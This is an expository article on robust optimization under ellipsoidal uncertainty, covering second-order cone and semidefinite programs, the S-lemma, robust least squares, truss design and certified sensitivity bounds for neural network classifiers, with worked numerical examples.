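# Worst-case design under ellipsoidal uncertainty and certified bounds on the sensitivity of learned models

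## Worst-case guarantees, ellipsoids and semidefinite programs

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for problems with uncertain data. It replaces the usual best guess with a set of possible values and seeks a decision that works for all of them. In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) trace much of the field's motivation to control engineering and its rapid growth to work in the late 1990s. Since about 2018, researchers have used much the same mathematics to prove that a small change in the input to a trained model, such as a neural network that labels images, cannot change its output much.

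Worst-case design and certified sensitivity bounds both start from the question of how bad the outcome can be when the data vary within a known set. For a bridge, the data are the loads, and the outcome is how far the structure deflects. For an image classifier, the data are the pixels, and the outcome is how far the score of the correct label falls. The known set, called the *uncertainty set*, contains all the data values or input changes against which the guarantee must hold. The guarantee covers nothing outside this set, so the choice of set matters as much as any calculation that follows.

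Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, give an example of what can go wrong without such a guarantee. They designed a truss, a frame of thin elastic bars, as an arm that carries a load at its far end. They measured its flexibility by its compliance, the energy the frame stores as it deforms, which is lower for a stiffer frame. The arm that was optimal for the intended load had a compliance of 1 under that load, but more than 3,000 times that under a certain other force ten times smaller. They then designed a second arm to withstand both the intended load and every small load of up to a tenth of its size, in any combination of directions at the ten free joints. This arm had a compliance of 1.0024 under the intended load and at most 1.003 under the small ones. The protection therefore raised compliance under the intended load by about a quarter of one percent. The increase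 will not always be so small, but Ben-Tal and Nemirovski argue that practical problems often have a large set of nearly optimal solutions, and that ordinary optimization tends to pick a fragile one at the edge of that set.

For the second arm, they solved a *robust counterpart*, an optimization problem in which every constraint must hold for all data in the uncertainty set. Since the set usually contains infinitely many points, the robust counterpart usually has infinitely many constraints, and no computer can check them one by one.

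### Finding a bad case and ruling one out

A single bad point disproves a guarantee, but proving the guarantee requires an upper bound on the damage over all points in the set. In machine learning, a search for a harmful input change is called an *attack*, and an attack that fails to find one does not prove that none exists.

An attack can miss the worst case even when the input is a single number. Suppose the damage is max(0, 10δ − 9), where the input change δ lies between −1 and 1. The damage is zero for every δ up to 0.9, then rises to its maximum of 1 at δ = 1. An attack that starts at δ = 0 and follows the slope uphill stops immediately because the slope there is zero. Twenty uniform random trials all miss the harmful region with a probability of about 36%.

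A set is *convex* if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight chord between any two points of the graph, and concave if its graph never falls below the chord. When one minimizes a convex function or maximizes a concave one over a convex set, every local optimum is also global, so a search that can find no better point nearby has found the best value. Finding the worst case means maximizing the damage function above, which is convex, so this guarantee does not apply. Boyd and Vandenberghe write in *Convex Optimization* that, for problems of this kind, local methods don't show how far their answer is from the global optimum, and the computation needed by methods that do find it grows exponentially with problem size in the worst case.

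If the damage is a convex function of the design for each fixed value of the data, then the worst-case damage is also convex in the design, because the pointwise maximum of any number of convex functions is convex. Choosing the best design is therefore still a convex problem. But evaluating even one candidate design requires maximizing over the data, which may be intractable, so a robust counterpart can be convex and still have no efficient algorithm.

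### A linear function over an ellipsoid

An *ellipsoid* is the image of a Euclidean ball under an affine map. It consists of all points c + Pu, where c is the centre, P is a matrix that sets the shape, and u is any vector of length at most 1. If P is diagonal, its entries are the half-widths of the ellipsoid along the coordinate axes. A non-diagonal P can tilt it. If P is singular, it squashes the ball into a lower-dimensional subspace, giving a *flat* ellipsoid. Flat ellipsoids are useful when some of the data are certain, or when the data can vary in only a few directions.

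Suppose the outcome depends linearly on the change in the data, so that a change δ alters it by w·δ for some fixed vector w. Let δ = Pu with ‖u‖ ≤ 1, where ‖u‖ stands for the Euclidean length of u. Then

w·δ = w·(Pu) = (Pᵀw)·u ≤ ‖Pᵀw‖ ‖u‖ ≤ ‖Pᵀw‖.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths. Equality holds when u has length 1 and points along Pᵀw, so the largest value is exactly ‖Pᵀw‖ and this u gives the change that attains it. The maximization is tractable because a linear function is concave as well as convex.

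For w = (3, 4) and P = diag(1, 0.5), we have Pᵀw = (3, 2), so the worst case is √(9 + 4) = √13, or about 3.61. The change that attains it is roughly (0.83, 0.28). In the smallest box around the ellipse, the two entries range independently over [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5]. The maximum over this box is 3 + 2 = 5, attained at the corner (1, 0.5). This is a valid upper bound for the ellipse, but it is nearly 40% higher than the ellipse's actual worst case.

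In higher dimensions the gap grows. For the unit ball in n dimensions and a vector w whose entries are all 1, the exact answer is √n and the answer for the enclosing box is n, so the box overstates the worst case by a factor of √n. With the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 grey image that factor is 28. It turns up again in neural networks: *SDP-CROWN* (2025) proves that semidefinite methods can improve on bound propagation by up to √n, for a network with a single neuron and input changes in a ball around zero. (Bound propagation is a fast method of verification that passes linear upper and lower bounds through a network layer by layer.)

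The linear formula is already enough to make a linear program robust. Let a constraint read a·x ≤ b, where x is the design and the coefficients a lie in the ellipsoid ā + Pu. The constraint holds for all of them exactly when

ā·x + ‖Pᵀx‖ ≤ b.

One inequality has replaced infinitely many. The added term discourages large values of x in directions where the coefficients are very uncertain, as Lobo, Vandenberghe and colleagues (1998) point out in *Applications of second-order cone programming*.

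### What ellipsoids describe and what they leave out

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski admit that convenience is part of the reason for choosing ellipsoids. A centre and a matrix describe the whole set. A list of scenarios soon becomes too long to use, since a box in 20 dimensions has more than a million corners.

A better reason to use ellipsoids is that they can represent correlations between entries. Suppose w is still (3, 4) and the entries of δ still have ranges of ±1 and ±0.5, but they move in step, so that δ is always a multiple of (1, 0.5). The set of possible δ is then a line segment, which is a flat ellipsoid, and the worst case is 5. If the entries move in opposite directions, along (1, −0.5), the segment tilts the other way and the worst case drops to 3 − 2 = 1, even though each entry has the same range as before.

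Such tilts arise naturally in statistics. The covariance matrix of a random vector records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. If a has mean ā and covariance matrix V, then a·x has standard deviation √(x·Vx). A margin of θ standard deviations requires ā·x + θ√(x·Vx) ≤ b, which is exactly the robust constraint for the ellipsoid with centre ā and P = θV^(1/2). For Gaussian data, Lobo and colleagues show that θ can be chosen so that a·x ≤ b holds with any required probability of at least one half. For a probability of 99%, θ is about 2.33.

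In 20 dimensions, this ellipsoid contains about one Gaussian draw in 2,000, not 99% of the data. The 99% guarantee applies to one fixed linear constraint, which most draws outside the ellipsoid also satisfy. For a nonlinear function, such as the output of a neural network, however, a probability statement needs an ellipsoid that contains the stated share of the data.

Ellipsoids also have limitations as models of uncertainty. They are symmetric about their centre, so they cannot represent a load that may rise but not fall. They have no corners, so a single ellipsoid cannot represent separate limits on each entry, such as each pixel's brightness lying between 0 and 1. (An intersection of several ellipsoids can, if some may be cylinders that extend without limit in some directions.) A covariance matrix used to define an ellipsoid is also itself an estimate. Bertsimas and colleagues compared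 uncertainty sets on a portfolio of ten assets with 300 months of past returns. The ellipsoidal set came close to the exact probabilistic solution in a small fraction of the computing time, but its results shifted substantially when they perturbed the returns by up to 2%. The results from a set built from separate intervals with a cap on total deviation hardly moved, though that set was more conservative to begin with.

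### Second-order cone and semidefinite programs

The robust linear constraint above has the form ‖Ax + b‖ ≤ c·x + d. It bounds the length of one affine expression in x (linear plus a constant) by another. A *second-order cone program* (SOCP) has a linear objective and constraints of this form. SOCPs are convex, and computers solve them efficiently.

When the data enter quadratically, or when the constraint itself concerns a matrix, one usually needs something more general. A symmetric matrix F is *positive semidefinite* if z·Fz ≥ 0 for every vector z or, equivalently, if it has no negative eigenvalue. For a 2-by-2 matrix with diagonal entries p and r and off-diagonal entry q, this means that p and r are nonnegative and pr ≥ q². A *semidefinite program* (SDP) is the problem

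minimize c·x subject to F₀ + x₁F₁ + … + xₘFₘ being positive semidefinite,

where the Fᵢ are given symmetric matrices. Vandenberghe and Boyd (1996), in *Semidefinite Programming*, note that for each fixed z the condition is an ordinary linear inequality in x. A single matrix inequality thus packs together infinitely many linear ones. This explains both why an SDP is convex and why it suits worst-case problems, which are also infinite families of inequalities. They report that interior-point methods, which approach the optimum through the interior of the feasible set, typically need between 5 and 50 iterations, with total effort that grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem size. One of their examples is the truss again: with a single known load and a fixed volume of material, choosing the thickness of the bars to make the frame as stiff as possible is an SDP.

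Every SOCP can also be written as an SDP, but Lobo and colleagues advise against solving it that way. They estimate that the work per iteration grows with the sum of the constraint dimensions for an SOCP method and with the sum of the squared dimensions for an SDP method. For constraints of dimension 100, the SDP method therefore needs about a hundred times as much work per iteration.

### Relaxations and certificates

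Many worst-case problems have no convex formulation of practical size. The usual response is to solve a *relaxation*, an easier problem with a larger feasible set, whose optimum is at least as bad as the true worst case. A small instance of a partitioning problem that Boyd and Vandenberghe treat shows how this works.

Three objects have to go into two groups. Every pair scores +1 if its members are apart and −1 if they are together. Record the group of object i as xᵢ = 1 or xᵢ = −1. The total score is −(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃), and the best arrangement, two objects against one, scores 1. With three objects one can try all eight assignments, but with n objects there are 2ⁿ. Instead, use the fact that each xᵢ² equals 1 to rewrite the score as

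3/2 − ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)².

A square is never negative, so no arrangement can score more than 1.5. The rewriting amounts to adding the constraints xᵢ² = 1 to the score, each with a weight, or *multiplier*, of ½. These three multipliers form a *certificate*, which anyone can use to check the bound without repeating the search or trusting whoever ran it. Finding the best multipliers is an SDP, even though the original problem is not convex.

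The corresponding relaxation replaces each of the three signs with a vector of length 1, and each product with a dot product. The vectors can point in any direction. Three vectors at 120 degrees to one another have pairwise dot products of −½ and a score of 1.5. No assignment to two groups achieves this score, so the relaxed problem's optimum lies outside the original feasible set.

A method is *sound* if it never certifies a false bound, though it may fail to certify a true one. A relaxation is *tight* if its optimum equals the true worst case. The bound of 1.5 comes from a sound method but is not tight. With four objects, the same calculation gives a bound of 2, and splitting them two against two attains it, so the relaxation is tight. Non-convexity loosens the first bound, but both bounds are valid and take little computation. When there is only one quadratic constraint, a theorem called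 the S-lemma guarantees under a mild condition that the relaxation is tight.

### Networks, margins and Lipschitz constants

Each layer of a feed-forward ReLU network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies the function max(0, x), called the *ReLU*, to every entry. The last layer usually omits the ReLU and gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The damage function max(0, 10δ − 9) is a network with one neuron. With more neurons and weights of both signs, the output is made of many linear pieces and is in general neither convex nor concave.

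The *classification margin* is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, so the answer is correct as long as the margin is positive. Verifying a classifier at a given input means proving that the margin stays positive for every input change in the uncertainty set. The *certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which this proof succeeds. *SDP-CROWN* reports experiments on networks with up to 65,000 neurons, where it describes traditional SDP methods as computationally infeasible and the bounds from bound propagation as notably loose.

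The *Lipschitz constant* is a cruder measure of sensitivity. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change, taken over all pairs of inputs (global) or over pairs in some region (local). For the linear function w·x with w = (3, 4), it is ‖w‖ = 5. If the margin at some input is 2 and the Lipschitz constant of the margin is 4, then no change shorter than 2/4 = 0.5 can alter the answer. A larger change may also leave the answer the same, because the steepest slope may lie far from that input. The one-neuron network has a global Lipschitz constant of 10, but its local constant between −0.8 and 0.8 is zero. An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant still gives a valid guarantee, with a smaller safe radius, but a lower bound found by sampling pairs of inputs gives none.

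## How ellipsoidal uncertainty became a semidefinite program, 1971–1998

Robust optimization began with A. L. Soyster's short 1973 note on linear programs with uncertain data. The variables in his model are nonnegative, and each column of the constraint matrix may lie anywhere in its own convex set. For instance, if xⱼ is the output of product j, column j lists how much of each raw material one unit of that product uses. A production plan is robust if no material runs out for every choice of columns from these sets.

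The robust counterpart is another linear program, in which every coefficient takes the largest value that its column's set allows. The constraint for one raw material involves one entry from each column. Since the columns vary independently and the outputs are nonnegative, the worst case for that material has all these entries at their maximum. The worst case for another material may occur at different values of the columns, but the plan must be feasible in both cases. A disc of possible columns therefore leads to the same plan as the square around it, even though no column in the disc has both entries at their maximum.

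Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call Soyster's column-wise model extremely conservative. They attach the uncertainty to the rows instead, so that one set describes all the coefficients of a constraint and can exclude the combination in which every coefficient is at its worst. Suppose a constraint has 100 coefficients, each equal to 1 give or take 10%, and every variable equals 1. In Soyster's model the left-hand side can reach 110. An ellipsoid allows a smaller margin if the errors are independent and have mean zero. For such errors, Bertsimas and colleagues quote a bound of e^(−Ω²/2) on the probability that the constraint is violated, where Ω is the ellipsoid's radius in units of each coefficient's maximum error. For Ω = 3 the margin is 3 × 0.1 × √100 = 3, so the left-hand side exceeds 103 with a probability of at most about 1.1%.

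Nemirovski (2012) writes in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* that researchers ignored Soyster's approach for over two decades before reviving it around 1997. He shows why the approach was needed using 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of test problems. In 13 of them, random changes of 0.01% in the uncertain data made the ordinary optimal solution violate some constraint by more than 50%.

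### The S-lemma

The theorem that made ellipsoids usable beyond linear constraints came from control theory, where engineers had long worked with components whose behaviour they knew only roughly. Suppose a motor responds to a signal σ with a force φ that is known only to lie between 0 and kσ, which means that φ(φ − kσ) ≤ 0. To prove that the system settles down, engineers look for a quadratic function of its state, similar to an energy, that decreases over time for every force in this range. The function's rate of change is also quadratic in the state and the force, so the proof must show that one quadratic inequality implies another.

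Pólik and Terlaky (2007), in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, trace the practical method for such problems to work by Lur'e and Postnikov in the 1940s, when the method lacked a well-founded theory. It was later named the S-procedure after an auxiliary matrix S, for "stability". It involves finding a multiplier that proves the implication. Yakubovich first showed when such a multiplier must exist in 1971, for the case of a single constraint.

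His theorem, the S-lemma, concerns two quadratic functions f and g of a vector x, neither of which has to be convex. Suppose that g(x̄) < 0 for at least one point x̄. Then f(x) ≥ 0 at every x with g(x) ≤ 0 if and only if there is a number λ ≥ 0 such that

f(x) + λg(x) ≥ 0 for every x.

If such a λ exists, then f(x) ≥ −λg(x) ≥ 0 wherever g(x) ≤ 0. The converse is surprising because it means that a true implication between two quadratic inequalities can always be proved by giving one number.

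The requirement that some x̄ satisfy g(x̄) < 0 is the *strict-feasibility* condition, often called the Slater condition. Without it the theorem fails even in one dimension. If f(x) = x and g(x) = x², the only point with g(x) ≤ 0 is x = 0, where f is also 0, so the implication holds. But for every λ, x + λx² is negative when x is negative and small enough. An ellipsoid of data always meets the condition, because u = 0 lies strictly inside the ball ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

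The multiplier condition can be checked with a matrix. A quadratic function x·Ax + 2b·x + c is nonnegative everywhere exactly when the symmetric matrix [A, b; bᵀ, c], where the semicolon starts a new row of blocks, is positive semidefinite. The multiplier enters this matrix linearly, so finding the best bound provable with a multiplier is an SDP.

### A worst case over the unit disc

Suppose a change δ = (δ₁, δ₂) in the data causes damage δ₁² + δ₂, where δ can be anywhere in the unit disc. The damage is convex but not concave, so maximizing it is not a convex problem. A search that starts at the centre and follows the slope moves straight up to (0, 1), where the damage is 1, and stops there.

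A number t is an upper bound on the damage if t − δ₁² − δ₂ ≥ 0 whenever δ₁² + δ₂² − 1 ≤ 0. By the S-lemma this holds exactly when some λ ≥ 0 makes

t − δ₁² − δ₂ + λ(δ₁² + δ₂² − 1) ≥ 0

for every δ in the plane, inside the disc or not. Collecting terms and completing the square turns the left-hand side into

(λ − 1)δ₁² + λ(δ₂ − 1/(2λ))² + t − λ − 1/(4λ).

If λ were less than 1, this would become negative for large δ₁, so λ must be at least 1. The squares can both be zero, so t must be at least λ + 1/(4λ). That expression increases with λ for λ ≥ 1, so the smallest t is 5/4, at λ = 1.

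The bound is the true maximum. At δ₂ = 1/2 and δ₁ = ±√3/2, the damage is 3/4 + 1/2 = 5/4. The multiplier λ = 1 certifies that nothing worse exists, because

5/4 − δ₁² − δ₂ = (δ₂ − 1/2)² + (1 − δ₁² − δ₂²),

and both terms on the right are nonnegative in the disc. The two worst points lie on opposite sides of the disc, and halfway between them the damage is only 1/2, so the landscape really does have separate peaks. Lecturers at Princeton University use the S-lemma to warn students against equating tractability with convexity.

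### Hidden convexity

Yakubovich's proof relies on an older theorem by Dines about pairs of *homogeneous* quadratic functions, which have no linear or constant terms. Dines proved that for any two such functions f and g, the points (f(x), g(x)) over all x form a convex set in the plane, even if f and g are not convex.

If the implication holds, no plotted point lies in the quadrant where f < 0 and g ≤ 0. The plotted set and this quadrant are convex and disjoint, so a line through the origin separates them. This means there are nonnegative numbers y₁ and y₂, not both zero, with y₁f(x) + y₂g(x) ≥ 0 for every x. Strict feasibility rules out y₁ = 0, because y₂g(x̄) would then be negative. Dividing by y₁ gives the multiplier λ = y₂/y₁. Yakubovich handled quadratics with linear and constant terms by adding a variable to make them homogeneous.

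In the disc example one can see the convexity directly. Rewrite the damage as

δ₁² + δ₂ = (δ₁² + δ₂²) + (δ₂ − δ₂²).

The second bracket, δ₂ − δ₂², is concave and does not depend on δ₁. Moving outward along the δ₁ direction from any point of the disc to its edge raises the first bracket to 1 without changing the second. The maximum is therefore 1 plus the maximum of the second bracket, or 1 + 1/4 = 5/4. Jeyakumar and Li (2013), in *Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints*, use the same idea for any quadratic function over a ball. They subtract a multiple of the squared length that leaves a convex minimization problem, then show that some solution lies on the boundary, where the subtracted term is constant.

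Their argument also explains the multiplier λ. If the disc has squared radius s instead of 1, the worst damage is √s for s up to 1/4 and s + 1/4 beyond that. This is concave in s, although the damage itself is not concave in δ. The slope of the worst damage at s = 1 is 1, which equals λ, so the multiplier is the rate at which the worst damage grows with the squared radius.

A second constraint can block the path to the boundary. Jeyakumar and Li's smallest example, in worst-case form, maximizes δ² − δ over a single variable subject to δ² ≤ 1 and δ ≥ 0. The maximum is 0, attained at both ends of the interval from 0 to 1. With one multiplier for each constraint, the best provable bound is 1, which is loose. But the single quadratic inequality δ² − δ ≤ 0 describes the same interval, and the S-lemma then gives exactly 0. The tightness of the bound therefore depends on how the uncertainty set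 is written as well as on the set itself. Jeyakumar and Li prove that the relaxation stays exact under extra linear constraints if there are more free directions, like δ₁ in the disc, than independent constraints.

With several constraints, the multipliers may even fail to prove any bound. Pólik and Terlaky point out that u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 together imply uv ≥ 1. A proof by multipliers would have to write uv − 1 as a nonnegative combination of the four constraint functions plus a quadratic that is nowhere negative. A positive multiplier on u² − 1 or v² − 1 would give that quadratic a negative square term, so both of these multipliers must be zero. The quadratic is then uv plus linear and constant terms, which takes arbitrarily negative values.

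### What interior-point solvers made possible

For a fixed design, the S-lemma reduces a worst-case check to a search for one number. Choosing the design at the same time requires solving a semidefinite program, and in 1971 there was no practical general method for large ones. Interior-point methods provided one around 1990. Bertsimas and colleagues list these methods, along with better computers, among the causes of the sudden interest in robust optimization.

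But these solvers need a finite list of explicit constraints, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski mainly aimed to convert robust counterparts into ordinary convex programs of moderate size.

For linear programs, they had already shown that almost any reasonable convex uncertainty set leads to a problem solvable in polynomial time. This requires only a routine that checks whether a candidate data point belongs to the set and, if it doesn't, returns a hyperplane separating the two. But they distinguished this theoretical tractability from the ability to solve very large industrial problems in practice. They preferred ellipsoids and intersections of ellipsoids because these lead to SOCPs, which interior-point methods had recently become able to solve at very large sizes.

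Ben-Tal and Nemirovski set out many of their results in 1995 working papers. El Ghaoui, Lebret and Oustry were developing robust counterparts at about the same time, mainly for uncertain SDPs, and the two lines of work met only while Ben-Tal and Nemirovski were writing *Robust Convex Optimization*. Control theory connects them, since El Ghaoui had co-written a 1994 book on matrix inequalities in control with Boyd, Feron and Balakrishnan, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski cite for the S-lemma.

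### Linear programs become second-order cone programs

By Theorem 3.1 of *Robust Convex Optimization*, the robust counterpart of a linear program is an explicit SOCP if the data lie in an ellipsoid or in an intersection of finitely many ellipsoids. For one ellipsoid, the robust constraint is ā·x + ‖Pᵀx‖ ≤ b, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

An intersection takes one more idea. Suppose δ must lie in two ellipsoids centred at zero, with matrices P and Q, and the outcome is w·δ. Split w into any two vectors p and q with p + q = w. Then

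w·δ = p·δ + q·δ ≤ ‖Pᵀp‖ + ‖Qᵀq‖.

Every split gives a valid bound, and the best split gives the exact maximum, because maximizing a linear function over a convex set is a convex problem whose dual has the same optimal value. The SOCP includes the split as extra variables, so the solver optimizes it together with the design. The box with half-widths 1 and 0.5 is the intersection of two strips, which count as ellipsoids unbounded in one direction. For w = (3, 4), splitting into (3, 0) and (0, 4) gives 3 + 2 = 5, the box's exact worst case.

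Ben-Tal and Nemirovski apply the single-ellipsoid formula to any constraint that is linear in its data, even if it is nonlinear in the design. One of their examples is a geometric program, a convex problem built from sums of exponentials, in which the coefficients multiplying the exponentials are uncertain.

A robust counterpart can be stricter than the worst single problem in the set. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example with two nonnegative variables that satisfy x₁ + x₂ = 1, a₁x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + a₂x₂ ≥ 1. The uncertain coefficients a₁ and a₂ each lie between 1/2 and 3/2 and always add up to 2. At least one of them is therefore 1 or more, so each individual problem has (1, 0) or (0, 1) as a feasible point. But a design chosen in advance must satisfy each constraint for every value its coefficient can take, including 1/2, even though a₁ and a₂ cannot both be 1/2 at once. No point with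 x₁ + x₂ = 1 satisfies both constraints at that value, so the robust counterpart is infeasible. If the constraints have separate, independently varying data and the design variables are bounded, the robust optimum equals the worst of the individual optima.

### An uncertain quadratic constraint, step by step

The S-lemma enters in Theorem 3.2, which deals with convex quadratic constraints. Such a constraint on a design x has the form

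‖Ax‖² ≤ 2b·x + c.

The data A, b and c vary together over an ellipsoid, so A = A₀ + u₁A₁ + … + uₖAₖ with ‖u‖ ≤ 1, and b and c are corresponding sums with the same u. The constraint is convex in x when the data are fixed, but finding the worst data for a given design means maximizing a convex quadratic function of u over a ball, which is the same non-convex problem as in the disc example.

The first step is to separate the design x from the uncertainty u. Let (1, u) be the vector u with a 1 placed in front, and let F(x) be the matrix with columns A₀x, A₁x, …, Aₖx. Then Ax = F(x)(1, u). The right-hand side of the constraint is affine in u, so it equals (1, u)·E(x)(1, u) for a symmetric matrix E(x). The corner entry of E(x) is 2b₀·x + c₀, the remaining entries of its first row and column are bⱼ·x + cⱼ/2, and all other entries are zero. Both E(x) and F(x) are affine in x.

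Next, *homogenize* the inequality by replacing the 1 with a variable τ. With z = (τ, u), the requirement becomes

z·E(x)z − ‖F(x)z‖² ≥ 0 whenever ‖u‖² ≤ τ².

This is equivalent to the original requirement. If τ is nonzero, dividing z by τ gives a point in the unit ball and only rescales the expression by τ². If τ is zero, u must also be zero.

The condition ‖u‖² ≤ τ² is a single quadratic inequality, and the point τ = 1, u = 0 satisfies it strictly. Let J be the diagonal matrix with 1 in the first place and −1 everywhere else, so that z·Jz = τ² − ‖u‖². By the S-lemma, the requirement holds exactly when there is a λ ≥ 0 for which

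E(x) − λJ − F(x)ᵀF(x) is positive semidefinite.

The infinitely many data points have disappeared. But the term F(x)ᵀF(x) is quadratic in x, and an SDP allows only affine entries.

The *Schur complement* removes this obstacle. For a symmetric matrix M and any matrix F, the difference M − FᵀF is positive semidefinite if and only if the larger matrix [M, Fᵀ; F, I] is. Multiplying the larger matrix on both sides by a vector with two parts, z and y, gives z·Mz + 2y·Fz + ‖y‖². For a given z, this is smallest when y = −Fz, which leaves z·(M − FᵀF)z. The first expression is therefore nonnegative for all z and y exactly when the second is nonnegative for all z. In the simplest case, [m, f; f, 1] is positive semidefinite exactly when m ≥ f².

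Applied here, the Schur complement turns the robust constraint into the condition that

[E(x) − λJ, F(x)ᵀ; F(x), I] is positive semidefinite.

This matrix is jointly affine in x and λ. If A has l rows, the matrix has k + l + 1 rows and columns, and each robust constraint adds only one new variable. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove an equivalence at every step, so a design is feasible for the SDP exactly when it satisfies the constraints for every point of the ellipsoid.

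The design and the proof that it is safe therefore come out of one convex problem. A variant of the disc example shows this at work. Let a designer choose x between 0 and 2, and let the damage be x²δ₁² + (2 − x)δ₂, so that a larger x makes the system more sensitive to δ₁ and less sensitive to δ₂. The choice x = 1 gives the earlier worst case of 1.25. To find the best x, minimize t subject to two small matrices being positive semidefinite:

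[λ, x; x, 1] and [λ, 1 − x/2; 1 − x/2, t − λ].

The first matrix expresses the condition λ ≥ x², and the second expresses λ(t − λ) ≥ (1 − x/2)². Both matrices are affine in x, λ and t, although neither condition is linear. The solution is x ≈ 0.87 with λ ≈ 0.75, and the worst damage falls to about 1.18. Without the theorem, a designer would have to choose a value of x, search for its worst δ, adjust x and repeat, without knowing whether any search had found the true worst case.

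Theorem 3.2 requires a single ellipsoid. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that the same problem is NP-hard for general intersections of ellipsoids, so no efficient exact algorithm exists for that case unless P = NP.

### Uncertainty on both sides of a constraint

Second-order cone constraints, which have the form ‖Ax + b‖ ≤ d·x + c, can have uncertain data on both sides. Theorem 3.3 also gives an exact SDP for these constraints if A and b lie in one ellipsoid, d and c lie in another, and the two pairs vary independently.

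Independence allows one to place a number s between the two sides. The largest possible left-hand side and the smallest possible right-hand side can then occur together, so the constraint is safe exactly when some s satisfies

‖Ax + b‖ ≤ s for all data on the left, and s ≤ d·x + c for all data on the right.

The inequality on the right is linear in its data and becomes a second-order cone constraint, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski write as a matrix inequality. For the one on the left, write Ax + b = p + Rw, where ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and the vector p and matrix R are affine in x. Squaring and applying the S-lemma would lead to a condition containing s², which is not affine. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski avoid this by writing the multiplier as μs and dividing the whole condition by s. The Schur complement then gives

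[s − μ, 0, pᵀ; 0, μI, Rᵀ; p, R, sI] is positive semidefinite,

which is affine in x, s and μ. (They treat s = 0 separately, where both p and R have to vanish.)

If the two sides share data, the split is still safe but can reject good designs. For example, the constraint |1 + u| ≤ 1 + u holds for every u between −1 and 1. But the left side can be as large as 2 and the right side as small as 0, so no single s lies between them for every u.

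### Robust least squares

Fitting a model by least squares means choosing x to make the residual ‖Ax − b‖ as small as possible, where A and b contain measured data. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, minimize the worst residual when A and b are uncertain but bounded. Let D be the matrix that contains the errors in A, followed by the errors in b as a last column. Suppose its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most ρ. The possible errors then form a Euclidean ball in the space of all entries. Let z be the vector x with −1 appended. The residual with errors is ‖Ax − b + Dz‖, and

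‖Ax − b + Dz‖ ≤ ‖Ax − b‖ + ‖Dz‖ ≤ ‖Ax − b‖ + ρ√(‖x‖² + 1).

The first step is the triangle inequality, and the second applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each row of D.

Some error in the ball attains this bound, so it is the true worst case. Let r be the unit vector along Ax − b, or any unit vector if the residual is zero, and take D = ρrzᵀ/‖z‖. This matrix has Frobenius norm ρ, and Dz = ρ‖z‖r points in the same direction as the residual, so their lengths add. The residual's length is a convex function of the errors, so maximizing it is again a non-convex problem, but this one has an explicit solution that doesn't require a multiplier.

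Choosing x then means solving an SOCP that minimizes s + ρq subject to ‖Ax − b‖ ≤ s and ‖z‖ ≤ q. El Ghaoui and Lebret report that this takes about as much work as one singular value decomposition of A, a standard matrix factorization. The term ρq discourages large x and so acts as regularization.

For the single equation 0.1x = 1, ordinary least squares gives x = 10 with a residual of zero. If ρ = 0.2, the worst residual for that answer is 0.2 × √101, or about 2.01. The robust solution is x ≈ 0.58, with a residual of 0.94 on the measured data but a worst residual of only 1.17. If ρ = 0.05, the robust solution is still x = 10, so a moderate error in the data is not always a reason to change the fit.

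In parallel, Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997) studied parameter estimation with bounded errors in *Worst-case parameter estimation with bounded model uncertainties*. They derived a closed-form expression for the solution and considered errors confined to selected columns of A. In the Frobenius-norm problem, the formula remains exact under this restriction. If b and the other columns are certain, the added term becomes ρ times the length of the part of x that multiplies the uncertain columns, because the worst D can leave the other columns unchanged.

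Other kinds of structure change the problem. In signal processing, A is often a Toeplitz matrix, whose entries are constant along each diagonal, so one uncertain number appears in many places. The worst D from the formula above is usually not Toeplitz, and the formula then overstates the worst-case residual. Suppose the residual on the measured data has length 3, and a single uncertain parameter can add a vector of length up to 4 at right angles to it. The worst residual has length √(9 + 16) = 5, whereas adding the lengths gives 7.

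With several parameters u₁, …, uₖ, the residual is p + Rw, where u = ρw and p and R are affine in x. Theorem 3.3 handles a left-hand side of this form, so the S-lemma again gives an exact SDP, and El Ghaoui and Lebret solve the structured problem in polynomial time. The equivalence depends on all the parameters sharing one ball. If each parameter has its own limit, the uncertainty set needs one quadratic inequality per parameter, and the S-lemma no longer applies.

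## Robust engineering design and the limits of exactness, 1997–2010

### A truss with 20 uncertain force components

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski first announced their general method in a 1997 paper on trusses. The design problem for their robust cantilever arm can be written exactly as a semidefinite program (SDP), even though finding the worst load for a given truss means maximizing a convex function.

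A load on this arm consists of ten forces in the plane, one at each free joint, so it is a vector with 20 entries. The intended load is scaled to length 1. The arm must withstand this load and every load of length up to 0.1, but this set of loads is not an ellipsoid, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski used the smallest ellipsoid centred at zero that contains it. That ellipsoid must have a half-width of at least 0.1 in every direction to contain the small loads, and must extend to length 1 to contain the intended load. It is therefore cigar-shaped, with a half-width of 1 along the intended load and 0.1 in the 19 perpendicular directions.

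The intended load lies at the tip of the cigar-shaped set, which therefore excludes the full intended load combined with any sideways force. The robust arm's compliance is still bounded in that case. Compliance is the squared length of a vector that depends linearly on the load, so its square root obeys the triangle inequality. The robust arm's compliance is 1.0024 under the intended load and at most 1.003 under the small loads, so under the intended load and a small load together it is at most (√1.0024 + √1.003)², or about 4. The original arm's compliance can exceed 3,360 under such a combination.

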